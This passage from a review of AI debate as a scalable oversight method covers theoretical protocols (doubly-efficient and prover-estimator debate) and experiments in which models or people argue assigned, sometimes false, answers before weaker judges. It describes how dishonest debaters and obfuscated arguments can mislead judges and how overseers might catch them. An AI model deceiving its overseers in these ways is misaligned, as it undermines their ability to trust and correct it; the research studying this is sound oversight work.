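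This evidence is limited because the people who built the obfuscated arguments also judged how hard they were to refute. A reader who asked under the post whether other experts could find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The work therefore shows that skilled people can produce arguments whose flaws they cannot find themselves, but it did not measure how often a trained model would produce such arguments or how often an independent expert would fail to find the flaws.

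Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when a random search would find its flaws. This can happen if the argument is short relative to the available computing power, or if overturning the argument would take many flaws. Later protocols each depend on one of these conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, deal with arguments that are short enough for the debaters to check in full. They consider a task that takes *T* steps, some of which call for human judgement, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a serious flaw. The debaters predict what people would say, while the judge can ask actual people. In the simplest version with cross-examination:

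1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step.
2. Bob goes through the steps and points to one that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

If Alice's conclusion is false, at least one step does not follow from the ones before it, and Bob can find it by carrying out each step himself. In the earlier example, he checks all 100 steps and points to the bad one. If Alice is honest, she only has to do the task and record it. The honest side's work therefore grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, which is little more than doing the task alone. The dishonest side cannot hide a mistake from an honest opponent, even with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the task is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

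People do not always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgements as probabilities. In their example, Alice is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and she leaves one out because of a methodological flaw. She has to state how likely a human rater is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, raters look at that one study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. If Bob does not object, the protocol draws the answer at random, with a 75% chance that it counts the flaw as present. Each debater contributes a random number to the draw, so Alice can't control the result.

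Small errors in many probabilities could still add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues limit this effect with a number *K*. If each judgement's probability changes by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer may change by at most about *K* points. The judge then needs a number of human answers proportional to *K*², which saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, or 100 for a task of 10,000 steps.

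The fixed number of human judgements can also be large. With *K* = 1, the constants in the 2023 protocol require roughly 20 million samples of human judgement to settle a single dispute. These constants come from a proof, and the version the researchers checked in Lean uses different ones. A practical protocol would need far fewer samples. The proof also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are right, so it does not cover systematic errors by the judge.

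Competition between debaters matters here because some classic theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail when the computation queries a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since studied doubly efficient single-prover protocols for such computations.

The main drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large program, that means documenting every part well enough to answer any plausible objection in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this text may be far too long to produce even if the AI's own reasoning is short. An expert can often recognise an answer using concepts that would take a very long time to justify to a layperson.

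### How little the judge has to read

When Alice does write everything out, the judge can ignore almost all of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines Debate Query Complexity (DQC) as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read to decide a question correctly. DQC includes bits read from both the question and the debate, but not the debate's total length. The judge can use the bits already read to choose where to look next.

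Take a calculation by a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob writes down the number of one gate whose output is wrong, or points to the final output if Alice's own figures contradict her answer. The judge reads that number and then three more bits, which are the output of the gate and its two inputs. For a circuit with *m* gates this gives

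DQC ≤ log₂ *m* + 3

With a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

The main theorem extends this to everything that debate can settle efficiently:

PSPACE/poly = { *f* : DQC(*f*) ≤ O(log *n*) }

Here *f* is a yes-or-no question about an input of *n* bits, and O(log *n*) means at most a fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly extends PSPACE by giving the computer a polynomial amount of advice, prepared beforehand for each input length. To prove that few bits are enough, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from an ordinary debate with a polynomial-time judge. Alice then writes out the judge's own calculation, and Bob points to a mistake in it. The actual judge checks only that place.

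They also prove that a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits if the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit input, since a judge who reads *k* bits can reach at most about 2*ᵏ* different positions. For a million-bit input this minimum is 20, and the paper's conclusion gives about 20 as the number needed for any problem. The theorem is slightly weaker, because the multiple of log *n* depends on how much calculation the original judge would have done. If that calculation took *n*³ gates, the upper bound would still be only about 63 bits.

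The 20 or 60 bits are not equivalent to as many human judgements on a real transcript, because a bit in a circuit has a fixed meaning, while a person usually needs the surrounding context to assess a line of an argument. More importantly, the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the bad gate and obfuscated arguments cannot arise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether so few bits are enough when the debaters' computing power is limited.

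### Asking the opponent for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting arguments into parts, so that nobody has to write out a whole argument. Earlier protocols of this kind required Bob to find the flaw in Alice's argument. In prover-estimator debate, Bob only has to estimate how likely each part is to be true, and Alice has to find the flaw in his estimates.

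1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states how likely the answer is to be yes. On average, Alice earns points in proportion to the probability that he gives her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
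4. These numbers imply a probability for the claim that Alice split. If it differs from Bob's earlier figure in the direction that Alice named, she wins points from him. If it differs in the other direction, she loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2.
6. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of further subclaims, and Alice wins or loses points in the same way.

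The 100-step argument now has ten blocks of ten steps. Alice falsely answers yes, and Bob gives yes a probability of zero, so she earns nothing at the start. When she lists the ten blocks, he says that exactly one is bad and that each has a 90% chance of being sound. When she picks a block and lists its steps, he says that at most one is wrong and that each has a 99% chance of being right. These numbers are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in the middle of the debate either.

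She can still say that 99% is too low for the final step. If the step is right she gains 0.01, and if it is wrong she loses 0.99. Since she doesn't know where the flaw is, her average gain is

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

An obfuscated argument therefore earns her nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this, called soundness. For any strategy Alice uses, there is an estimator who needs only moderately more computing power than she does and against whom she gains nothing on average by lying. If Alice lies on a fifth of the questions, she earns at most 80% of what an honest prover could guarantee, plus a margin that Bob can shrink by computing more.

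### When doubt defeats a true argument

Bob could give the same probabilities when all 100 steps are right. Alice would know that every step is sound, but she could only show that one of his figures should have been 100% instead of 99%. The protocol penalizes such groundless doubt by raising the stakes at each level of the debate by a factor of ρ, which the designer chooses in advance.

In this example, the final round is worth 1 point and Alice's opening reward is worth 1/ρ³. With ρ = 10, Bob saves 0.001 at the start by assigning her true answer a probability of zero, but he loses 0.01 at the end, so he comes out behind. With ρ = 4, he saves about 0.016 and still loses only 0.01, so he comes out ahead and an honest Alice ends up with less than she should.

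How large ρ has to be depends on how easily small doubts about the parts overturn the whole. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a way of splitting a claim ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being changed from its true value,

chance that the verdict on the claim changes ≤ ρ × ε

Their example is whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 200 of 300 studies do. Overturning the majority takes serious flaws in 50 of those 200. If the 50 are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being flawed, and the majority disappears every time. In this worst case, the conclusion's chance of changing is four times each study's chance of being flawed, so ρ = 4. If each supporting study had only a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion would have at most a 4% chance of changing. If a claim requires all ten of its subclaims, an error in one chosen at random overturns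 it, so ρ = 10.

Choosing a large ρ for every debate would make the reward for a correct answer too small to train on. An honest prover can count on only 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points on average, where *d* is the number of times the debate splits a claim. With three splits and ρ = 4, training would need on the order of 64 debates for a useful signal, compared with about 1,000 if one of ten subclaims were checked at random at each level. With ρ = 10, debate would have no advantage over random checking.

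The honest prover can lose if every way of splitting a true claim into subclaims is too unstable for the chosen ρ. Soundness does not require stability, so the protocol still doesn't reward false claims, and in training, failing to reward a true claim does less harm than rewarding a false one. But the stability condition limits what the protocol can supervise. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step fails, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical subclaims to Lean and using debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

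The physics debates are a harder case for prover-estimator debate. Barnes and Christiano found that even honest arguments in those debates were long and could fail because of a single error. An overseer needs a protocol that protects the judge from false arguments and also lets true ones win, and prover-estimator debate may therefore do only the first.

The theorem also requires the honest prover to be able to answer every subclaim that comes up. Its guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the judge may still be wrong on particular questions. Each additional subclaim in a split multiplies the bound on Bob's computation by about eight, so the splits have to be small. The proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities against the true answers, but finding those answers would take exponential computing power, so in practice training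 would have to find such an estimator some other way. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

### An attempt to train the prover and the estimator

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both the prover and the estimator on questions from QuALITY. They started with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, and later added models with three and eight billion parameters. The prover split the claim that a given answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator gave probabilities. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 judged the final subclaims, and Guan and Hou treated the judges' majority vote as the truth.

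The estimator was updated every iteration using its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. The prover was trained with reinforcement learning and updated every fifth iteration. This schedule follows the theory, according to which the estimator should adapt to the prover before the prover changes again.

Neither role learned much. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 0.6, and its Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed its behaviour. With the larger models, the Brier scores still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. In a debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims were barely related to the claims they were meant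 to support, and the estimator gave nearly every claim a probability close to 50%, even though it could read the story.

Guan and Hou say that these results do not refute prover-estimator debate, but they describe the failures as structural rather than a product of scale, which their experiments don't establish. The run with the smallest model lasted at most 100 iterations, or about 20 prover updates, and the prover hardly changed. Because the players never got near an equilibrium, the run is not evidence that the equilibrium has the wrong incentives. The models also failed at tasks that the theorem takes for granted, such as splitting a claim into relevant parts. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their experiments did not test whether the protocol handles obfuscated arguments, because the debates were shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws.

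The failure is therefore evidence mainly against this implementation. But it also exposes a gap in the case for the protocol, because the theorem does not guarantee that training will make the debaters play well. Guan and Hou recommend first making sure that the bottom-level judgements are reliable and the subclaims are coherent, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate. They would test the protocol on deep arguments with hidden flaws only after joint training becomes stable.

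## Experiments where the debaters read a text the judge cannot see

Many experiments on judged debate involve no training. Two debaters read a story from the QuALITY dataset that the judge has not read, and the experimenter measures whether their debate helps the judge answer a question about it. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers using this dataset first reached a negative conclusion about debate and then a positive one. Much of the change came from how they set up the comparison.

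### How a hidden story imitates a gap in ability

The experiments need questions that people can usually answer only after reading the story. Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and that everyone got right after reading it at leisure. Of the four answers to each question, they used the correct one and the wrong one that readers had found most tempting. The stories are mostly obscure science fiction, so outside knowledge rarely helps. In 91% of the debates in Michael et al., the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being correct.

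A debater could still win by making up a plot, so the debaters can support their claims with verified quotations. In Khan's version, a debater marks a passage as a quotation, and a program searches the story for the same string, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. The judge sees each quotation labelled as verified or unverified and is told to trust only the verified ones. The program confirms that the words are in the story but does not check whether they support the claim, so the misplaced physics lesson in the debate about Teena would be labelled as verified.

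Researchers call this kind of design sandwiching. They cannot directly test whether debate helps people supervise a superhuman system, because nobody could mark the answers. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers behind the NYU experiments, describes testing instead whether the protocol raises a non-expert to the level of an expert whose answers can be checked. In these experiments, the expert is someone who has read the story.

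The imitation fails in one important respect, because the judge lacks information rather than skill. Letting the judge read the story would remove the gap, but showing a difficult proof to someone who supervises a better mathematician might not help. The debaters' knowledge also comes from a single document that they can quote. Michael and colleagues point out that an expert's intuition, built up from many examples, may have no such short justification, and Khan and colleagues make a similar point about facts that a model learned in training and can't cite.

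### Arguments did not help judges who could skim the story

In the earliest of these experiments, the judge could see the story only briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories and argue for assigned answers to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short excerpts from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was larger if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

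The judges were 194 crowdworkers with 90 seconds per question. For some questions they saw only the story, for others they also saw the excerpts, and for others the excerpts and both arguments. The excerpts improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. Judges were right on 63% to 70% of questions with the story alone, 72% to 74% with the excerpts, and 68% to 72% with the excerpts and the arguments. The ranges cover the three ways Parrish's team had chosen the wrong answers. Of the 91 judges who completed a survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

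Neither argument replied to the other, so the team added a second turn to make the study more like a debate. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had ten writers rebut the earlier arguments. The team tried out 32 judges, kept the best 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw the story and the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 72.8% with the arguments and 72.2% with the rebuttals. Neither difference was significant. A larger incentive to abstain when unsure made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still had no significant effect.

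The researchers rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average and found that most rebuttals addressed the argument they were meant to rebut, so poor writing does not explain the result. Some questions may have been unsuitable. For example, both answers to questions about a story's mood were often defensible.

The comparison was also demanding, because judges who could skim the story and read the relevant excerpts were already right about 75% of the time. The experiments measured only what arguments added to that. They show that written arguments can be useless to someone who has the evidence, but not what happens when the judge has no other way to get it.

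### Human debaters and a fully hidden story

Michael and colleagues did not let judges read the story. Judges saw only what the debaters wrote, which could include up to 250 characters of new quotation per speech, and they could ask questions. Because the judge could always ask for another round, a debater had to expect a reply to any false claim.

The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve of them were on New York University's debate team and six belonged to the research team. The researchers also used GPT-4 as debater and consultant, always with a human judge. Between February and August 2023 they collected 413 sessions.

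| Protocol | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
| Human assigned consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 assigned consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

The score rewards confidence in the right answer and deducts points for extra rounds. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Human debate was the only protocol in which the average judge scored higher than −1.

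Judges were ten points more accurate with human debate than with human consultancy. Dishonest human consultants, who had no opponent, fooled the judge 40% of the time. Michael's team found that in 52% of the wrong verdicts in consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater had left out important evidence, which happened in 46% of the wrong verdicts. A quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could rebut a lie.

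The evidence for the ten-point difference is not very strong. Its *p*-value is 0.04, and it is one of several possible comparisons among four protocols. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 20 points. The researchers also added consultancy and GPT-4 partway through, so the participants differed between protocols, although they ran checks with partial controls.

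Debate did not help when GPT-4 was the debater. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges of GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because clumsy lies are easy to spot, while even an honest consultant can leave a judge with some doubt.

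Michael and colleagues infer that as debaters become more skilled, judges become more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Judges' accuracy was higher with humans arguing than with GPT-4 in debate (84% compared with 78%) and lower in consultancy (74% compared with 80%). But neither GPT-4 figure differs significantly from either human figure, and two levels of skill are too few to establish a trend.

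The contrast with Parrish's result is also hard to interpret because Michael's team changed several things at once. They hid the story, allowed unlimited rounds, let the judge ask questions, and compared debate with consultancy instead of with a judge who had excerpts.

### Model debaters and model judges

Khan and colleagues ran their main experiments between November 2023 and January 2024, with GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant and both models and humans as judges. In the human test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. The researchers had chosen these judges from a pool of 30 based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their decisions. The selection did not use the correct answers.

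| Protocol | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Debate in which the judge may ask questions | lower than debate | 88% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | at least 89% expected |

The last human figure is an estimate from QuALITY's annotators, and the 60% for direct answering comes from a separate set of 24 questions. The advantage of debate over consultancy was significant for human judges, whether or not they could ask questions.

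In debates, human judges were right more often than their stated confidence implied. They gave 65% of their verdicts with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were correct. Combining the verdicts of up to six judges on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

It is unclear why GPT-4 debaters helped here when they had not helped Michael's judges. A newer model and selection among many drafts may have contributed, but in Khan's first trial, human judges were already at least 86% accurate when plain GPT-4 debated without such selection. The prompts probably mattered too. Khan's debaters could privately list possible quotations before writing and were instructed to attack the opponent's case in the second round. Without that instruction, they tended to repeat themselves, which was also the main complaint about GPT-4 in Michael's experiment.

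Khan's team also had to stop debaters from conceding. Models trained to be honest often admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, which made judging trivial and inflated the judge's accuracy. The team therefore chose prompts by how often the debaters using them won, rather than by how often the judge was right. But the debaters were still models trained to be honest, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the results would hold for a deceptive model.

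The table omits open consultancy, which would have been a hard baseline to beat. GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it read the story, so a judge who always deferred to it would have scored about the same, well above the 76% from debate. Debate is therefore useful here mainly to a supervisor who suspects the expert might argue for something false.

### Why persuasion helped in debate and hurt in consultancy

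The best-known claim in Khan's paper is that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts. The researchers made debaters more persuasive without training them, mostly by best-of-N, in which the debater writes N drafts of each argument. A scoring model that, like the judge, has not read the story reads each draft alongside a placeholder for the opponent's speech and estimates the probability that it would pick the debater's answer. The draft with the highest probability goes into the debate. In one example, a debater had to argue that a narrator does not see Gorb, an Earthman posing as an alien, as a hero. Best-of-N would choose a draft that scored 99.98% over one that scored 95.4%.

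The other method, critique and refinement, worked less well than best-of-N. A critic that had read the story pointed out weaknesses in a draft, such as repeated or inaccurate quotations. A scoring model picked the most helpful criticism, and the debater revised the draft to address it.

To rate persuasiveness, Khan's team ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made by applying these methods in different amounts to four models. Opponents argued both sides of 291 questions, because some answers are easier to defend. The researchers then converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂,

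expected win rate of debater 1 = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

Plain Claude 2.1 had a rating of 0 by definition. GPT-4-Turbo with 16 drafts had a rating of 141, which means it should win about 69% of debates against plain Claude 2.1. A developer can calculate the rating without knowing the right answers, and so could use it to improve debaters on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Next, each debater argued against a copy of itself on 400 other questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. Since both copies had the same advantages, accuracy could rise only if those advantages helped the side with the right answer more, and separate ratings for right and wrong answers confirmed that they did. This is probably because the story is more likely to contain a decisive passage for the right answer, and sampling more drafts raises the chance that one of them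 includes it. Stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotations and invented fewer.

In consultancy, the judge's accuracy fell as the consultant became more persuasive. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human feedback already defend right answers well and wrong answers badly, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improves their arguments for wrong answers.

Part of debate's 22-point lead with model judges also came from the judge being gullible in consultancy. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes Khan's model judge as far too easy to exploit, since it believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Combined with its 54% accuracy, this implies that it accepted roughly 94% of right answers and rejected only 14% of wrong ones. Human judges were harder to fool, and debate's lead with them was ten points. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play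 Improves Judge Accuracy* later found that stronger debaters also helped a judge that had been trained to be better calibrated.

Other results in Khan's paper limit the claim about persuasion. The link between rating and accuracy was weaker when a different model from the judge scored the drafts, and sampling more than 16 drafts brought no further gain. Human judges were less accurate with two lower-rated debaters than with GPT-4, which is consistent with the claim. But results were similar for those two debaters even though their ratings were 139 points apart, so a rating from model judges is only a rough guide to what persuades people. These findings all concern models from 2023 and do not show whether the trend continues for debaters that are much better at both arguing and deceiving.

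### A small replication

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming reran Khan's published code on 40 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo in every role and only one draft per argument. The run took about four hours and cost around $60. The judge was right on 40% of questions when it answered directly, 82.5% after a debate, 75% after a debate in which it could ask questions, and 85% after reading the story. In consultancy, it was right 97.5% of the time when the consultant defended the right answer and 32.5% when the consultant defended the wrong one. Fleming reports an average of 57.5%, but the two figures average 65%.

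The gain over direct answering is much bigger than chance would produce. The smaller differences are not informative, because the standard error on the debate figure is about six points. Debate and reading the story, for example, differ by one question out of 40. The replication used the same code, model and dataset as the original, so it shows that others can reproduce the basic result but not that the result generalises. It does not test the claim about persuasion, because Fleming switched off best-of-N.

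The consultancy figures support Khan's explanation of why persuasion hurts in consultancy. A consultant arguing for the right answer already convinced the judge 97.5% of the time and could hardly improve, while one arguing for the wrong answer succeeded 67.5% of the time and had much more room to improve.

### Finding evidence or weighing arguments

Because these judges could not read the story, it is unclear whether debate helped them weigh arguments or mainly showed them the right passages. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which uses the same design, argues that debate helps judges weigh arguments, since a judge who sees only the transcript has to decide on the quality of the arguments. But the transcript also contains quotations from the story, which seem to account for much of the benefit.

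The most direct evidence comes from a test in which Khan's team varied what the GPT-4-Turbo debaters could submit. Compared with debates that allowed both quotes and arguments, accuracy was lower when debaters could only argue, because the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily, and much higher when they could only quote. The free-text arguments therefore made the verdicts worse on balance, since they let the wrong side explain away the evidence. The same pattern appeared in consultancy, and it agrees with Parrish's first experiment, in which excerpts helped but arguments did not.

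When Khan's team surveyed its human judges, 16 replied, and 81% of them said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, so further rebuttal didn't help them. GPT-4-Turbo did better when it read the story than when it judged any debate about it. Debate closed about 62% of the gap between answering directly and reading the story. Kenton and colleagues also found that judges did worse with a debate than with the article itself.

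Judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment did better with debaters than with consultants, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average and the consultants revealed 5.8%. The simplest version of the retrieval explanation, that debate shows the judge more of the text, is therefore wrong. The judge needs the passages that one side would prefer to leave out, and an opponent has a reason to find them. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters also need less evidence because a claim becomes more credible when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. This would be a gain in verification, and their data are consistent with it, but the data would look much the same if the opponent simply supplied better quotations.

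Khan's human judges did no better when they could ask questions, and Khan's model judges gained nothing from extra rounds. The most likely reason debate helped in Khan's experiments but not in Parrish's is therefore that Khan's judges could not look at the story, although nobody has run an experiment that varies only this.

Retrieval is still useful for oversight. A supervisor ruling on a scientific question cannot read the whole literature, and two opponents searching it for each other's omissions could save a lot of work. But this requires a trusted source to check quotations against. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without one, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is correct, and the judge could not find out. The judge also has to take the results of the check into account, and Khan's first model judges gave unverified quotations as much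 weight as verified ones until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

Khan's team had tried debate without a hidden text before it settled on QuALITY. With GPT-4 as both debater and judge, debate did worse than the best method without debate on nine of ten benchmarks. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. On the very hard science questions of GPQA, the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case. GPT-4 debaters also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, on tasks such as MMLU. The team suspected that the judge's reasoning limited the results and recommended trying again with the next generation of models.

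## Experiments where the judge sees the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested debate both when a text was hidden from the judge, as in the QuALITY experiments, and when the judge saw the whole problem. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and every question had one right and one wrong answer.

- In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of the GPQA science questions in which the hidden text was an expert's explanation of the right answer.
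- In five tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. These were MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA, TruthfulQA and PrOntoQA, a set of logic exercises about what follows from statements such as "Fae is a cat".
- The ninth task, MMMU, has college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see.

Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and consultant. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

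### Debate compared with a judge working alone

When the experimenters assigned the sides, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in all three groups of tasks. Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline, so the comparison with direct answering is more informative.

| Judge | Debate vs direct answering, article hidden | Debate vs direct answering, whole problem visible |
|---|---|---|
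| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, the difference was not significant either.

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, while Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters and so did not need their help. That leaves GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the best stand-ins for a human supervisor, and debate helped them slightly or not at all. One result at *p* = 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence that debate helps when the judge sees the whole problem.

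The transcripts suggest that many of the failures came from the judge. Kenton's team read 24 debates in which Gemini Pro 1.5 gave the wrong verdict. In 11 of the 12 from PrOntoQA, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 from TruthfulQA were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that supported its answer.

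Judges did about as well after one round of debate as after three, and choosing the best of four drafts for each speech did not noticeably help. Asking the judge to reason step by step either had no significant effect or made it less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect these results are partly because developers train and test models on answering questions directly, which makes judging a debate less familiar to them.

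The link between debaters' persuasiveness and judges' accuracy was also weaker than in Khan's experiments. Kenton's team rated five debaters by how often they won. When the article was hidden from judges, they were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. When judges could see the whole problem, the debaters' ratings and the judges' accuracy both varied less, probably because the judges depended less on what the debaters wrote. All five debaters still won more easily when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one.

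### When the stronger model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also looked at what happens when the stronger model defends the answer it prefers. For this, they reused existing debate transcripts, keeping only those in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly.

In open consultancy, the judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, where an opponent always argued for the other answer, the judge was much better at noticing when the stronger model was wrong but somewhat worse at accepting its answer when it was right.

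This trade-off can leave overall accuracy unchanged or lower it. The stronger model was right on 84% of the questions where the judge saw everything, so each percentage point of accuracy the judge loses on those 84% has to be offset by a gain of more than five points on the other 16%. For the best judge, overall accuracy was roughly the same in open debate as in open consultancy. For weaker judges, it was lower in open debate. The trade-off may still be worthwhile for training, where wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections.

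The format causes part of the loss on right answers, because the opponent has to attack even an answer it would have chosen itself. Kenton and colleagues suggested trying debates in which both sides choose their answers freely and may agree.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested such a format on 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. In their proposer-critic debate, the critic first declares whether it agrees with the proposer's solution. Both then make two rounds of speeches, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this debate with open consultancy on the same solutions and with a solution-only baseline, in which the judge sees only the problem and the solution.

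With Gemini 3.1 Pro as debater and Gemini 3 Flash as judge, 75 of the proposer's 120 solutions were right and 45 were wrong.

| Proposer's solution | Consultancy: approved | Consultancy: rejected | Debate: approved | Debate: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 74 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| Wrong | 22 | 23 | 10 | 35 |

After consultancy, the judge approved 49% of the wrong solutions. After debate, it approved 22%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two verdicts, and for each verdict

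F1 = 2 × correct uses / (2 × correct uses + missed cases + wrong uses)

In consultancy, the score for the verdict "incorrect" is 2 × 23 / (2 × 23 + 22 + 1) = 0.67 and the score for "correct" is 0.87, which average 0.77. In debate, the scores are 0.88 and 0.94, which average 0.91. Most of the gain therefore comes from rejecting wrong solutions.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. The table gives macro-F1, with the critic's own score calculated from its published error rates.

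| Debater / judge | Task | Judge with solution only | Critic's own verdicts | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
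| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the first three pairs, macro-F1 was 14 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider this lower figure more reliable. The other two pairs showed no significant gain, although the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about three to five points.

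For the three pairs that benefited, false approvals as a share of all verdicts were 7 to 10 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy, while false rejections hardly changed. But Opus 4.5 made the fewest false approvals when it saw only the solution. It wrongly approved 16% of all solutions that way, compared with 18% after debate and 28% after consultancy. Without a critic it rejected too many correct solutions, so most of its gain from a critic came from accepting more of them.

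### Two conditions for a useful critic

According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps under two conditions. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the table, the critic's own verdicts beat the solution-only judge's by 12 to 20 points in the first three pairs, but not by any useful margin in the last two. A model being better at checking solutions than at producing them isn't enough, because that was true of every pair.

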